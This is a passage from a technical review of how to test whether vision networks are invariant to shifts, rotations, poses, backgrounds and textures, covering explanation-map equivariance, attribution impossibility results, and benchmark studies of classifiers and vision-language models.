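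For concept detectors, the condition applies to a layer rather than to the network's output. A convolutional layer's activations shift with the image, so a stripe detector applied to that layer may give a different result when a zebra is shifted, even if the network's output stays the same. This makes concept methods more sensitive than attribution maps to the invariance of the representation. They still don't measure it directly, because a detector's result can stay constant while parts of the layer it doesn't use vary.

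Crabbé and van der Schaar turn these expectations into two scores. For an explanation e(x) and a group G with |G| members, they are

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)]

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), g′e(x)],

with g running through G. For numerical explanations, the similarity s is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores. For yes-or-no explanations it is the proportion of matching entries. A perfect explanation scores 1. In the example with the baseline (0, 1), the cosine between (1, 2) and (0, 3) is about 0.89. The group contains only the swap and the identity, which always contributes 1, so the equivariance score is about 0.95. When a group is too large to sum over, as with the reorderings of a long list of points, they average over a random sample of its members.

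The cosine stays the same when a map keeps its pattern but doubles in strength. More importantly, a score of 1 doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a map that copies the photograph is perfectly equivariant but has nothing to do with the network. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore present their scores as one criterion among several.

### Explanations that change with the units

A map can also change even when the network processes the picture in the same way. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. To cancel this shift, they changed each first-layer unit's bias from b to b − wᵀm, where w is the unit's weights and m is the constant added to the input. Both networks therefore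 have the same weights, the same gradients and the same output for every digit.

A single unit with weight 2 and no bias outputs 2 for a white pixel, whose value is 1, and 0 for a black pixel, whose value is 0. In the second encoding, white is 0 and black is −1, and a bias of 2 keeps the outputs the same. But input times gradient changes from 2 to 0 for white and from 0 to −2 for black, so the nonzero scores move from the white pen strokes to the black background.

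In the experiment with digits, input times gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros each gave different maps for the two networks. The plain gradient and integrated gradients with a black baseline each gave the same map for both. Black was 0 in one encoding and −1 in the other, so the difference between image and baseline stayed the same.

A black baseline doesn't always help. Kindermans and colleagues also added a fixed pattern of chequered boxes, m, to every image x and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The boxes then appeared in the maps from integrated gradients with every baseline they tried. Adding the boxes to the baseline x̄ would have removed them from the maps, because (x + m) − (x̄ + m) = x − x̄. So the example counts less against integrated gradients than against choosing a baseline without considering how the data were prepared.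 But the method doesn't supply the right baseline, and a user may not know every step of the preparation.

### Nearly invariant networks

Exact invariance fixes the gradient map, but approximate invariance hardly constrains it. Take the function x², which is invariant to a change of sign, and add a tiny ripple:

h(x) = x² + 0.01 sin(1000x).

Changing the sign of x now changes the output by 0.02 |sin(1000x)|, which is at most 0.02. The slope is 2x + 10 cos(1000x), so a ripple that barely changes the output can dominate the gradient. If the invariance were exact, the slope at −x would be minus the slope at x. Here it differs from that value by 20 cos(1000x), which can reach 20.

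At x ≈ 0.503 the sine is zero and the cosine is 1, so the outputs at x and −x are identical. The slopes at these two points are about 11 and 9, but an invariant function with slope 11 at x would have slope −11 at −x. Comparing the gradients would therefore suggest a complete failure of invariance, even though the outputs match.

Real networks can behave similarly. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked one image classifier and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while its gradients lost their equivariance. They advise against assuming that the two properties decline together.

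The missing condition is low curvature, meaning that the gradient changes slowly from one image to the next. Suppose that a change g never alters the output by more than ε, and that along any line through the space of images the slope of the difference d changes at a rate of at most C. If d had slope s somewhere, it would take a distance of at least s/C in either direction for the slope to fall to zero. Over that stretch d would change by at least s²/C in total. But d always lies between −ε and ε, so s²/C ≤ 2ε, and

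s ≤ √(2εC).

For the ripple, ε is 0.02 and C is 20,000, which allows a slope of up to 28. If C were 2, the limit would be 0.28, and the gradient test would be informative.

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proves a related bound on how much the gradient can differ between neighbouring images, and proposes training networks to keep the curvature small. Ordinary networks often have high curvature. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes how small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can drastically change an explanation map while the output stays constant, and attributes this to curvature. Networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have kinks where the curvature has no upper limit. Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation limits the curvature.

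### Three reasons why a map may change

If the explanation map of a rotated photograph differs from the rotated map of the original, there are three possible causes. The network may treat the two photographs differently. The explanation method may violate one of the conditions above, for instance through its baseline. Or the rotation may have changed more than the photograph's orientation.

The last possibility arises because few changes to photographs are exact rearrangements of pixels. Rotating by ten degrees requires resampling, in which each new pixel blends several old ones. Even a half-pixel shift turns the pattern 0 1 0 1 into uniform grey if we average neighbours with wrap-around. A network that responds to fine texture may then change its output and its map because the texture is gone, not because of the shift.

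Padding causes a different problem. Suppose a shift moves an image one pixel to the right, drops the last column and fills the first with black. Repeating this shift enough times turns any photograph black, so a network that was exactly invariant to it for every image would give every photograph the same output as a black image. Useful networks can be invariant to padded shifts only for some images, such as those where the object stays in the frame, and the derivation of the equivariant gradient doesn't apply directly to these networks.

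A test of invariance through maps therefore needs a control. We can apply the same method and transformation to a network whose architecture makes it invariant. If its maps also fail to move with the image, the problem lies in the method or the transformation. Crabbé and van der Schaar use such networks in their main experiments, so they can attribute an imperfect score to the explanation method. For shifts, the simplest control is a network without subsampling.

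No pixel-based control will be exactly invariant to a ten-degree rotation, so for that transformation the control can only supply a score for comparison. A clean control also doesn't show how far the tested network is from invariance. If the tested network has much higher curvature than the control, a negligible difference in its output could produce a large difference in its map, so we would have to measure the outputs as well.

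The simplest case is the plain gradient with an exact rearrangement of pixels. Mathematically, neither the method nor the transformation can cause a mismatch here, so any mismatch beyond rounding error proves that the network is not exactly invariant, though the departure may be too small to matter.

### Methods that make every map equivariant

One response to unstable explanations is the group averaging described earlier, which Crabbé and van der Schaar use to make any explanation invariant. This suits concept detectors, but not attribution maps, which ought to move. Averaging the maps of all shifted copies without shifting them back would smear an equivariant map evenly over the frame. For attribution maps we have to undo each transformation before averaging:

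ē(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹e(gx).

This map satisfies ē(hx) = hē(x) for every h in the group, because replacing x by hx only reorders the sum and applies h to the result. This holds whether or not the network is invariant. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ is not invariant to swapping its two pixels, and its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. The averaged map is (½, ½) everywhere, which is equivariant but gives both pixels equal weight even though the second has no effect. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn that enforcing invariance on an explanation makes sense only if the network itself is invariant.

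*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) applies this kind of averaging to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and often produce maps with a visible grid. The method treats each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, and splits the layer's derivative into that matrix and a term for how the matrix changes with the input. It discards the second term, which can amplify tiny perturbations. It then computes the remaining map for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates the maps back, averages them and multiplies the result by the image. The rotations stay within 20 degrees, so the equivariance is local and approximate.

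Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on four standard transformers with photographs from ImageNet. DAVE's highest-scoring location fell inside the target object more often than the best competing method's, by 1.4 to 11.9 percentage points. DAVE also placed a larger share of the total score inside the object's bounding box for three of the four networks, and a smaller share for the fourth. Maps that fall on the object score well on both measures whether or not the network relied on the object, so a faithful map of a network that recognized cows by the grass around them would score badly.

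Stable DAVE maps can't show that a network is invariant, because DAVE's averaging suppresses the disagreement between maps that would be evidence against invariance. Wróbel and colleagues chose their range of rotations by measuring how little the networks' output probabilities changed, which is a kind of evidence the averaged maps can't provide. DAVE may well still give a clearer picture of a network that we already know to be invariant.

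### What complete and linear attributions can reveal

An attribution map can move perfectly with the cow and still mislead us about which pixels matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for methods with two popular properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output for the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the network is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

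Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP reveals an input's features one at a time, fills in those not yet revealed with values from other data, and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders.

The theorem concerns a local question, such as whether the output for "cow" would respond to a small change in one grass pixel. It assumes, first, that the pixel can take values outside the small range in question and that the baseline puts some weight on those values, as a black image usually does. Second, it assumes that for any behaviour of interest inside the range, the networks under consideration include one that shows that behaviour there and is made of two linear pieces outside the range. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

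Under these assumptions, take any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects a dependence on the pixel, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports none, both for the least favourable network. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

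An example with one pixel shows why. Let the pixel's value be 1 and the baseline 0. Network A's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at a pixel value of 0.8, then stays flat. Network B's output falls from 0 at the baseline to −1 at 0.8, then climbs steeply, passing through 1 at a pixel value of 1. Completeness gives the pixel a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both networks, although small changes to the pixel leave A's output unchanged and strongly affect B's. A network that always outputs 1 behaves like A near the image, but completeness gives its pixel a score of 0. Linearity extends the example to full images, since a network may depend on one pixel alone.

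The plain gradient can tell A from B, because it depends only on the network's behaviour at the image. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects dependence for small enough changes, whereas complete and linear methods fail even then. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

The theorem allows for the worst possible network, which training may not produce. Bilodeau and colleagues address this limitation with a proof and experiments. For a simple family of polynomials with randomly drawn coefficients, they prove that a complete and linear score has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all tests. On the image datasets, the plain gradient and the other local methods also performed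 about as well as guessing.

The image experiments tested single pixels, and people rarely read a map to learn whether one pixel matters, so the results are less damaging than they sound. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments did not test how well maps of trained networks identify whole regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues for scoring groups of features. It proves that scores for separate features can fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed.

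Another reply is to give up completeness. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distant baseline with small random changes around the input, and scores a feature by how much fixing its value reduces the variance of the output. The scores no longer depend on the network's behaviour far from the input, which is what makes the scores of A and the constant network differ. But a variance cannot show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. VARSHAP also scales the noise for each feature by that feature's variance in the training data. If the centre pixels of the photographs vary more than those at the edges, the noise doesn't move with the image, and the method loses its guarantee of equivariance.

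Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds to our knowledge of a network as a whole. They start with all the functions that agree with the network's prediction for one input and keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels.

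By this standard, a gradient is informative about a linear function because it determines the whole function. It is uninformative if the function may deviate from a straight line by tiny, steep wiggles like the sine ripple above, because these can produce any slope at the chosen point. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions.

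This is consistent with the gradient's success in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerned only the immediate surroundings of one input, but it means that inferring anything further away requires extra knowledge. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative if we know that the function has small slopes and low curvature, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood. Exact invariance is also extra knowledge, because it lets us work out the gradient at every transformed copy of an image from the gradient at the original, but it does not limit what the network does between those copies.

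A separate difficulty arises when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (covering all the features) at once. If one network relies on the grass and an equally accurate one on the cow's head, a ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about one of them.

An attribution score means little without the assumptions behind it, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them, including the baseline and the distribution of perturbations. In a test of invariance, it would also help to report whether each of these is transformed along with the image.

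Bilodeau and colleagues' own recommendation is to state the question precisely and then query the network directly. To find out whether a pixel matters, we can set it to many random values within the range of interest and see whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. Suppose that the range has width δ and the output's slope never exceeds L. With n evaluations, this test never reports a dependence that isn't there, and it detects a real one with a probability of at least

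1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 evaluations give a 90% chance of detection. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough, under comparable limits on the slope. The required number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so an experimenter can't test every possible change to a whole background and has to choose which changes to try.

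## Tests that change the input or the setting and watch the answer

The most direct test of invariance is to change an input, or test the network in a new setting, and see whether its answer changes. This requires no access to the network's internals. Researchers report the results as accuracy, the share of right answers, or as consistency, the share of inputs whose answer stays the same. Accuracy can hide changes that consistency reveals. If a change makes 15 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and another 15 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but consistency is at most 70% because at least 30 answers have changed.

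### Small shifts and unusual poses

Azulay and Weiss measured how often six trained networks changed their answers when an image shifted by one pixel. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and made pairs of images that people can't tell apart. In one procedure they cut a random square out of a photograph, resized it to fit the network's input, and moved the square by one pixel. In another they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black frame of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel within the frame. The top answer changed for about 5 to 14% of the cropped pairs and 11 to 29% of the framed pairs, depending on the network.

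Azulay and Weiss moved every image by the same amount, rather than searching for shifts that would fool the networks. Some of the changes in the top label could have come from near-ties between two labels, so they also measured how much the probability of the original top label changed. It changed by about 3 to 9 percentage points on average.

The second procedure can seem unfair because the networks hadn't trained on small pictures in black frames. Azulay and Weiss respond by distinguishing full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns like those in its training data. The results rule out full invariance. Crops resemble the training images, so we would expect their lower rates if the networks were partially invariant.

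Turning an object in depth alters its image far more than a shift does. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the image classifier Inception-v3 on such turns by rendering 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, such as a school bus and a fire truck, on a plain background. The classifier labelled 83% of the renders from ordinary viewpoints correctly, slightly more than its 77% on ImageNet photographs, so rendering alone did not make the objects hard to recognize. But when the researchers chose positions and orientations at random, its accuracy for the median object was 3.09%. They could also find errors by turning an object only 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network got right.

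Small object size explains some of the failures behind the 3% figure, because the random poses included distant objects as well as upside-down ones, and the correct answers clustered at positions close to the camera. Size doesn't explain the sensitivity to small turns. Brighter or darker lighting changed the typical object's accuracy by only about 2 points, but accuracy was so low that it had little room to fall.

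Two other classifiers trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3 also got wrong at least 99% of the poses it misclassified, and an object detector trained on different photographs got 75.5% of them wrong. This suggests a gap in the training photographs more than a quirk of one network. Training on the difficult poses did little to close the gap, because the networks still generalized poorly to other objects of the same classes, much as Perin and Deny's networks failed to extend a rotation from nine digits to the tenth.

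Later models vary in how well they recognize objects in unusual poses. Ollikka, Abbas and Perin (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people excelled at this task, while several vision networks and large models including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 were brittle. The exception was Gemini 1.5, which was highly robust. When the researchers limited viewing time, people's accuracy fell to the level of the networks, although they made different errors. So even people may not form an invariant representation at first glance, and may need further processing to recognize an upturned chair.

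Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, add a comparable step to existing networks. Their method, FoCal, generates transformed versions t(x) of an image x and gives each an energy E, which is low for images that look typical. It passes the version with the lowest energy to the classifier f:

t* = argmin E(t(x)), y = f(t*(x)).

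Rotating a photograph of a cow by quarter-turns gives four images, counting the original. These four are the candidates whichever one we start from, so the method selects the same image each time and the answer can't change. The energy used to select it comes from two pretrained models: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

For rotations in depth the guarantee is only approximate, because a generator has to generate the sides of the object that the photograph doesn't show. FoCal still achieved about 50% higher accuracy than a fine-tuned CLIP on the most difficult viewpoints. This makes the combined system more invariant without changing how sensitive the classifier inside it is to pose.

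### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much classifiers use an object's surroundings by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, so guessing would give 11% accuracy. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored as follows.

| Test images | Accuracy |
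|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from another photograph of its own class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |
| Background without the object | 17.8% |

The second row is a control. Cutting and pasting lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 14 points even when the new background suited the object, and a random background lowered it by 6 more. Without this control, a reader would attribute the whole 20-point drop to the background's class. The background's class accounted for 6 to 14 points across the five ImageNet-trained networks, and for 13 to 22 points in networks trained only on images from the nine classes.

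Xiao and colleagues also looked for worst cases, and for 87.5% of the objects they found a background that made a classifier answer with the background's class. Networks got about 35% of the test images right with the original background but wrong after a random swap. This figure probably overstates how much networks depend on context, because it includes images where the pasting caused the error.

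Training can reduce a network's dependence on the background. A network trained on images with randomly swapped backgrounds was 17.3 points more accurate on such images than one trained on the originals, and it scored only 15% when shown backgrounds alone. It also lost some accuracy on the original photographs, where the background had been useful.

More recent models show the same dependence. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured it on a finer scale by placing objects on 1,137 backgrounds whose classes ranged from closely related to unrelated. They ranked the classes using the last layer of an ordinary classifier, which holds one list of weights per class. Two classes count as close if their lists point in similar directions, a measure they averaged over ten networks.

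Accuracy fell steadily as the background became less related, by 9 to 19 percentage points from one end of the scale to the other. This happened in all 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, so learning from captions didn't remove the effect. Accuracy still fell when the researchers controlled for the size and position of the objects and for visible seams.

Two further tests separated the object from its surroundings. Placing the object on a black, white or noise background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points compared with the original photograph. With the object removed, six representative models still gave its exact label for 13.3% of the backgrounds on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels.

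The scale reflects only what classifiers treat as related. The decline reappeared when Bersch and colleagues built the scale from several independently trained vision models, but not when they used distances in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The steady decline is also an average over many backgrounds and doesn't predict the result for each one. A minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with human-made surroundings, produced the opposite trend.

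### Texture against shape

A cow's hide looks much the same in a meadow and on a beach, and from the left and the right. A network that recognizes cows by their hide could therefore pass many tests that change the cow's position, background or pose without representing its shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely on texture in this way in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

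They made 1,280 such images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four of their networks recognized. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose a category, with no instruction to prefer shape or texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

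The architecture didn't force this preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which made local texture useless as a cue, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result chose shape 81% of the time. A network restricted to local texture, in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the right label among its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10% of the repainted ones, even after training on them. Training on ordinary ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn the shapes of whole objects.

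Several later studies question what these experiments measured. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the score is a ratio, so a network that picks the shape label for 8% of images and the texture label for 2% gets the same score as one that picks them for 80% and 20%. The scoring also leaves out most of the labels the networks can output. When Kim and colleagues allowed all labels, CNNs gave the shape label for 4% of the images on average and the texture label for 21%, so most of their answers matched neither.

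People had difficulty with the textures too. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Kim and colleagues made a new set of images that showed shapes and textures separately and more clearly. CNNs recognized 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so they can use shape when an image shows it clearly.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the mixed images also spread the texture over the background, so it covers more area than the shape. They also distinguish preference from reliance. A network may follow texture when the cues disagree and still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. To measure reliance, they removed one kind of information at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained.

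Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. The researchers conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape. This dependence, too, varies with training, since a ResNet-50 with a modern training procedure kept 62% on the 6 by 6 grid.

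But shuffling 36 pieces may simply do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

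1 − J(altered) / J(clean),

which is 0 if the categories remain as separable as before. They compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which distorts shape. At equal damage, all five CNNs lost more accuracy to the blurring. By this measure the networks rely more on texture after all.

This reversal depends on how the studies altered the images and measured the damage. Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffled grid with smooth warping because shuffling creates false edges, so the two studies didn't destroy shape in the same way. Equal damage to hand-designed features also needn't mean equal damage to the information that a network or a person could use. Whether these CNNs rely more on texture or shape in ordinary photographs is still open. The narrower finding that they follow texture much more often than people do when the two conflict in the original mixed images has held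 up.

### Rotation and vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so researchers can ask them directly about a transformation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) uses SERGE to do this, a set of images ranging from photographs and paintings to sketches and characters. Most of the characters come from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in 50 scripts, many of them rare.

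Each trial shows two images. In half the trials the second is a rotated copy of the first, and in the other half it is a rotated copy of a different image. The model answers yes or no to "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" The table gives the share of matching pairs each model recognized.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Omniglot characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.00% | 84.83% | 70.19% |
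| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.33% | 73.17% | 55.10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.33% | 14.50% | 13.62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.50% | 0.83% | 2.06% |

Nine people each judged 60 pairs of characters and made no mistakes. False alarms also matter, because a model that always answered yes would recognize every matching pair. GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted about 19% of the pairs of different Omniglot characters but none of the pairs of different photographs.

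The columns aren't perfectly comparable because Qiu and colleagues turned the photographs and sketches by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, but the characters by 10 to 90 degrees. In a supplementary test, they turned the photographs and sketches by 10 to 90 degrees too, and GPT-5.2 recognized 97.86% of the photographs and 91.59% of the sketches. The gap between sketches and characters is therefore larger when the angles match, although these rotations left visible white corners on the photographs.

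To answer the question, a model has to recognize that a rotation links the two images. Invariance is not enough, because a model can treat two images as the same object by ignoring the rotation. When Qiu and colleagues asked the models to name the object in the rotated pairs from seven options, all of them scored between 94.5% and 100%. Qwen3-VL-8B named every object in the photographs correctly but accepted only 0.5% of the true rotations. Its low score in the table is therefore not evidence that it names objects differently when they are rotated.

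High scores are also ambiguous, because the false pairs show two different photographs and a model can reject them by comparing their contents, without working out any rotation. Unfamiliar characters offer fewer such shortcuts, and Qiu and colleagues take the drop in scores on them as evidence that the models rely on familiar meanings.

A second SERGE task comes closer to testing invariance. The model is given one character at full size and another at 10 to 90% of that size, and has to decide whether they are the same character. All six models in the main comparison scored above 95% on printed and handwritten English letters, but only 74 to 83% on Omniglot.

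The wording of the question affects some of these results. Qwen2.5-VL-32B mostly answered no to the original question. When Qiu and colleagues rephrased it as a choice between two statements, the share of true Omniglot pairs the model recognized rose from 13% to 89%, but the share of false pairs it rejected fell from 95% to 39%. Much of the improvement on true pairs came from the model switching from one default answer to another. Gemini-2.5-Pro's results hardly changed with the wording.

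Examples and training can help without this trade-off. After two worked examples, GPT-5.2 recognized 85% of the rotated pairs in the Malayalam script, up from 34%, and it rejected false pairs almost as often as before. Qiu and colleagues also trained the language part of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to describe sketches. The training contained no questions about rotation, and the vision part stayed fixed, but recognition of rotated sketches rose from 13% to 82%. At least in this model, the vision part already supplied much of the necessary information, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that encoder features stay similar under rotation.

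In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with turntable photographs of 73 objects. Given two views of an object, GPT-5.4 was 97.9% accurate at telling whether it had turned, but 53.1% accurate at classifying the turn as small, medium or large. People classified 88.9% of the turns correctly, and guessing would give 33.3%. Detecting a turn may require only noticing that two pictures differ, but estimating its size requires some grasp of how the views are related. Three open models that the researchers examined closely gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees for more than 90% of their exact estimates, and they did much the same without any images.

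*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates recognition from reasoning about rotation in another way. The researchers showed models short strings that remain readable upside down and asked what each would read after a half turn. For example, 16 becomes 91. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% of the strings correctly in either orientation but predicted only 0.3% of the rotated readings, and the best of nine models predicted 6.1%. Models also had trouble when given the strings as text, so the difficulty isn't only in reading images. Because the correct answer changes with the rotation, this is closer to a test of equivariance than of invariance.

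### New places, homes and hospitals

A controlled test changes one factor that the experimenter has thought of, but a new environment changes many nuisances at once, including some that nobody has listed. The usual method compares a network's accuracy on new images from its training locations with its accuracy on images from other locations.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used images from camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed spot, so all the images from one camera have nearly the same background. Their classifier correctly labelled about 81% of new images from the locations where it had trained, and 59% from other locations. When they cropped the images to the animal, these figures rose to 92% and 80%, which roughly halved the gap. The background left inside the crop could explain part of the remaining gap, as could the angle,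 distance and lighting at each site.

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had people photograph household objects in their own homes, following instructions about the room, the camera's viewpoint and the object's orientation. Many photos therefore showed objects in unusual positions or places, such as a chair on its side or an oven glove outside the kitchen. Classifiers that did well on ImageNet were about 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on the classes that the two datasets share. *ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction* (Borji, 2020) found that cropping the images to the object reduced this loss but did not remove it.

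Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained the pneumonia detector mentioned earlier on X-rays from two hospital systems and tested it at a third. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it, fell from 0.931 at the hospitals where it was trained to 0.815 at the new one.

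Zech and colleagues showed how misleading the first number was by scoring every patient using only their hospital. This gave an AUC of 0.861, because about 34% of the X-rays from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other.

Methods that learn from several environments, such as invariant risk minimization (IRM), should help with this kind of problem. To find out whether they do, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a common testbed of seven datasets, including Colored MNIST and part of Terra Incognita. The researchers train each network on all but one of a dataset's environments, then test it on the remaining one.

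With the same architecture and tuning effort, ordinary training averaged 66.6% across the datasets, IRM 65.4%, and the best method 67.5%. On the camera traps, ordinary training scored 46.1% and IRM 47.6%, so neither came close to solving the problem.

The results on Colored MNIST, the dataset Arjovsky and colleagues had used to show IRM's advantage, help explain this. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings by its accuracy in the training environments, IRM averaged 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5%. When they chose the settings by accuracy in the test environment, IRM reached 67.7% and ordinary training 57.8%. IRM can therefore find a more stable rule, but a user without data from the new environment can't tell which settings produce it.

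Large and varied training sets have achieved more. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2%. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned web images, without training on ImageNet's labels.

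CLIP may have learned to disregard rooms and viewpoints, or its training images may have included so many of them that few in ObjectNet were new to it. The second would be partial invariance in Azulay and Weiss's sense. Accuracy on ObjectNet can't show which explanation is right. But CLIP did worse on unrelated backgrounds in the tests by Bersch and colleagues, and it made errors on the uncommon views that Singhal and colleagues studied. These results suggest that the variety of its training images explains at least part of the improvement.

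### Is context a legitimate cue?

Many of these studies treat a loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds as a fault. One could object that surroundings are evidence a good observer should use. A brown shape in a distant meadow is more likely to be a cow than the same shape on a ski slope. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that people use backgrounds too.

Probability theory supports the objection. Suppose that an animal is equally likely to be a cow or a horse, that cows are four times as likely as horses to stand on grass, and that horses are four times as likely as cows to stand on sand. Suppose also that an unclear outline favours "cow" by 2 to 1, and that outline and background are independent given the animal. Multiplying the odds gives 8 to 1 in favour of a cow when the background is grass, but 2 to 1 in favour of a horse when it is sand, so an ideal observer would change its answer with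 the background.

The same calculation shows when the answer should not change. If the outline is clear and favours "cow" by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still 250 to 1 for a cow when the background is sand. So a network that weighs context properly should lose accuracy mainly on objects that are hard to make out. Xiao and colleagues' networks misclassified 87.5% of objects on worst-case backgrounds, which suggests that they gave context too much weight. But cutting objects out roughly also makes them less clear, which may explain some of the errors.

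A second reply is that context is good evidence only while its relation to the label stays the same. The factor of four holds on farms where cows graze and horses stand on sand. On a farm with the opposite arrangement, a network that has learned this factor will treat the ground as evidence for the wrong animal.

The purpose of the answer matters too. Knowing the hospital helps predict whether a random X-ray from Zech and colleagues' combined collection shows pneumonia, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which of two patients in the same ward needs treatment. A model that used only the hospital would give both patients the same score, so its AUC within a hospital would be 0.5.

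### What a stable answer leaves open

If a new background changes the answer from "cow" to "horse", and a control rules out the pasting as the cause, the background must have contributed to the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. In the example with the clear outline, the odds in favor of "cow" fall from 4,000 to 1 on grass to 250 to 1 on sand. The ground now counts against "cow" instead of for it, but the answer is still "cow".

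Tests that remove information have a similar problem when a network can use more than one cue. Suppose that a network answers "cow" whenever it finds either a cow's hide or a cow's outline. If blurring removes the hide, the network can still use the outline, and if scrambling removes the outline, it can still use the hide. Its answer stays the same in both tests even though the evidence for it changes, so the network appears to rely on neither cue when it depends entirely on the two.

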